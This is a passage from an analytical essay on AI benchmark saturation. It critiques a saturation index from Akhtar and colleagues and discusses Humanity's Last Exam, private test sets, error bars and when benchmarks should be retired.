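Akhtar and colleagues checked the effect of this choice on their own data. With the full *n*, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3 per cent) stayed in the same band, though their order changed little (rank correlation 0.92). They report that most of the changes in their checks were between neighbouring bands. But the benchmark in the example drops three bands, and by the formula any 500-item benchmark in the "high" band would drop at least two. The index is therefore better for comparing the saturation of two benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

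The bands are also hard to reconcile with the ordinary significance test. Two scores differ significantly at the 95 per cent level if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of 0.02. With the enlarged standard error, the gap between the first and fifth models would not be significant on most benchmarks in the "low" band.

The index doesn't measure the second condition, closeness to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model always reaches it. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 because its top five models are within 1.1 points of one another. These models score only around 79 per cent, and Akhtar and colleagues describe this as probable stagnation.

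Looking at the top score as well helps to tell the two apart. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorted benchmarks by type of task and found that the highly saturated maths benchmarks all had top scores near 100 per cent. Most writing benchmarks also had a high index, but their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to matters of taste, which prevent any model from getting a perfect score. Faulty tests can also prevent a perfect score, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

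### Age, size and authorship

Akhtar and colleagues took most of their benchmarks from the reports that major developers publish with new models, requiring each benchmark to appear in at least five reports. They added others to fill gaps and left out any without an up-to-date leaderboard. Twenty-nine of the final 60 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. These counts depend on the use of √*n* and include stagnant benchmarks such as LiveBench.

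Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were highly saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old. The figure for new benchmarks is perhaps more striking, though LAVA-M also lasted only about a year and a half. If each age group had about 20 benchmarks, the 12-point difference would have a standard error of about 16 points, so it could easily be chance. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is not statistically significant.

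The study nevertheless calls age one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, along with test size. This finding comes from a model that also accounts for popularity, answer format, language and other properties. Such a model can reveal an effect that other differences between benchmarks had hidden. It explains 88 per cent of the variation among the 60 benchmarks, but because it uses nine kinds of predictor and some combinations of them to fit so few cases, this is weak evidence that it would predict saturation in others.

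The choice of benchmarks may also hide part of the effect of age. A benchmark that researchers abandoned years ago because every model had mastered it probably has no current leaderboard and so is not in the sample. Even a clear age effect would be ambiguous, because older benchmarks have been through more rounds of tuning and more generations of better models. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated tuning as the explanation but say their data do not identify the cause.

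The link between larger tests and lower saturation results partly from how the index is calculated. With the example's scores of 80.9 and 77 per cent, the index would be 0.96 for a test of 100 items and 0.63 for one of 10,000. Larger tests have a real advantage because they measure small differences more precisely, but the finding doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that they last longer. The evidence is weak because crowdsourced benchmarks, the main comparison, were older on average. Akhtar and colleagues name two examples, one of which is ARC-AGI. It has lasted partly because new versions were released, and the best models have since nearly saturated the newest version under some test settings.

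Several other properties made no clear difference to saturation. Multiple-choice benchmarks were about as saturated as those with free answers, and benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than those without, but they were also older, and researchers have had longer to find faults in old benchmarks.

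### Four private benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that hiding the test data does not appear to prevent saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Since 31 of the 60 were not highly saturated, there was about a 7 per cent chance that all four private ones would be among them even if hiding the data had no effect. A simple count therefore could not have shown a benefit at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, even if none of the private benchmarks had been highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values, which contain more information than a count, but with four private benchmarks that comparison could detect only a very large effect.

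To find out whether secrecy prevents overfitting, Akhtar and colleagues would have needed Böhme's comparison of gains on a public test and a matching hidden one, which they did not make. Studying more private benchmarks would not have settled the question, because a hidden test also saturates when models learn the task.

Their practical advice is more modest and easier to accept. They warn benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone as a long-term defence against saturation. Makers may still want to keep test data private for other reasons. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into a single index, raised the index's share of private test data from 20 to 40 per cent, with the stated aim of making it harder for developers to game.

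### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly, although experts wrote the benchmark to be difficult. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it when leading models were already scoring above 90 per cent on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organisers considered only those that several leading models answered incorrectly. The best model in the original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), scored about 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

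The two figures are not quite comparable. The organisers had removed questions that the models of the time answered correctly, which lowered those models' scores. Tools also raise scores, and if they include web search, a model may find the answers online. Han and colleagues measured that effect in 2025 and found it was only about half a point over the whole exam. In late November 2026, the best score without tools on the makers' leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 54.8 per cent, still nearly seven times the original best.

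Akhtar and colleagues gave the exam an index of 0.22, or low saturation, while the November leaderboard gives 0.34, or moderate. The top six scores were 54.8, 46.5, 46.4, 46.1, 44.5 and 44.3 per cent. Without the leader, the index would be 0.95. Because the formula uses only the first and fifth scores, one model far ahead of the rest can lower the index even when the others are nearly tied.

A benchmark can look more saturated than it is if its leaderboard lists the same model more than once and the entries are treated as separate models. In mid-2026, for example, the top three scores on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* were 55.5, 54.9 and 54.4 per cent, but the second and third belonged to one model, Claude Opus 5, at two reasoning settings.

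The makers have started to prepare replacements. In September 2026, they swapped some easy questions for harder ones in a new version of HLE-Rolling, a copy of the exam that they keep correcting. They also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on HLE-Diamond when Artificial Analysis tested it in October, so the new set has much less room for improvement than the original had in early 2025.

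The makers also wrote private questions of equal quality and difficulty to measure overfitting to the public ones. Comparing scores on the two sets is nearly what Böhme's definition requires, but Scale Labs reports no scores from the private set. The harder questions in HLE-Rolling came from the private set, so the remaining private questions may now be easier than the public exam.

### Four pieces of advice

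Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to measure more finely (for example, with larger tests), renew the questions, report error bars, and decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.

The case for larger tests comes more from statistics than from the 60 benchmarks. A score of 50 per cent has a standard error of 1.0 point on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 1.6 points on the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond. HLE-Diamond's makers accepted that loss of precision to get better questions, which may be worthwhile if the old ones contained many errors.

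Removing easy questions can make a test look more precise than it is. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company cut CritPt, a science benchmark, from 70 problems to 40 by dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose one of those models solves 60 of the 70 problems and another solves 55. The cut widens their gap from 7 percentage points to 12.5, but the difference is still five problems, so the evidence that the first model is better is no stronger.

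Akhtar and colleagues point to Dynabench, which keeps collecting questions designed to defeat current models, as a way to renew benchmarks. Dynabench was not among their 60 benchmarks, but LiveBench and LiveCodeBench were. Both receive new questions and still had saturation indices of 0.99 and 0.77. Two cases are too few to draw a conclusion, but there is a reason to expect saturation despite new questions. New questions keep out leaked answers, but if they are no harder than the old ones, they won't separate models that have mastered the old ones.

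The case for error bars is statistical and does not depend on the results from the 60 benchmarks. Scale Labs already uses error bars to rank models. It counts one model as better than another only if their 95 per cent intervals do not overlap, so the models with the second to sixth highest scores share second place. But these intervals account only for chance. If a model has memorised a tenth of the answers, its score will be too high and its interval will not widen to reflect the error.

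Akhtar and colleagues did not study what happens when makers retire a benchmark, but GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows the risk of doing so too early. Its top five scores in their data ranged from 82.9 to 87.7 per cent, which puts it in the "high" band. GPT-5.5 later scored 96 per cent in CAISI's tests, so the benchmark could still register about 8 points of progress. Artificial Analysis dropped it as saturated in September 2026. A retirement rule that also required a top score near the ceiling would have kept it in use for longer.

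Evaluators can also keep the same questions and score the answers differently. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the answers of eight strong models in pairs, in a knockout tournament, on each of four nearly saturated benchmarks. The rankings agreed closely with those from judging every possible pair (rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00) and needed less than half as many calls to a model. But a language model also judged the full set of pairs, so the agreement does not show that either ranking is right. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, models with more correct answers tended to rank lower when the judge compared every pair (correlation of −0.57). The scores were so close that this could be chance, or the judge may have rewarded something other than correctness.

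*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 simple prompts, arranged in groups of four variants. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right in single attempts, but scored 80.5 to 92.4 per cent under a stricter rule that required consistent success across repeats and variants. Much of this wider spread comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 96 per cent of the time will get four independent attempts all right 85 per cent of the time, while one that is right 98 per cent of the time will do so 92 per cent of the time. Chance differences between models grow in the same way, so the wider gaps are not necessarily better evidence of which model is best.
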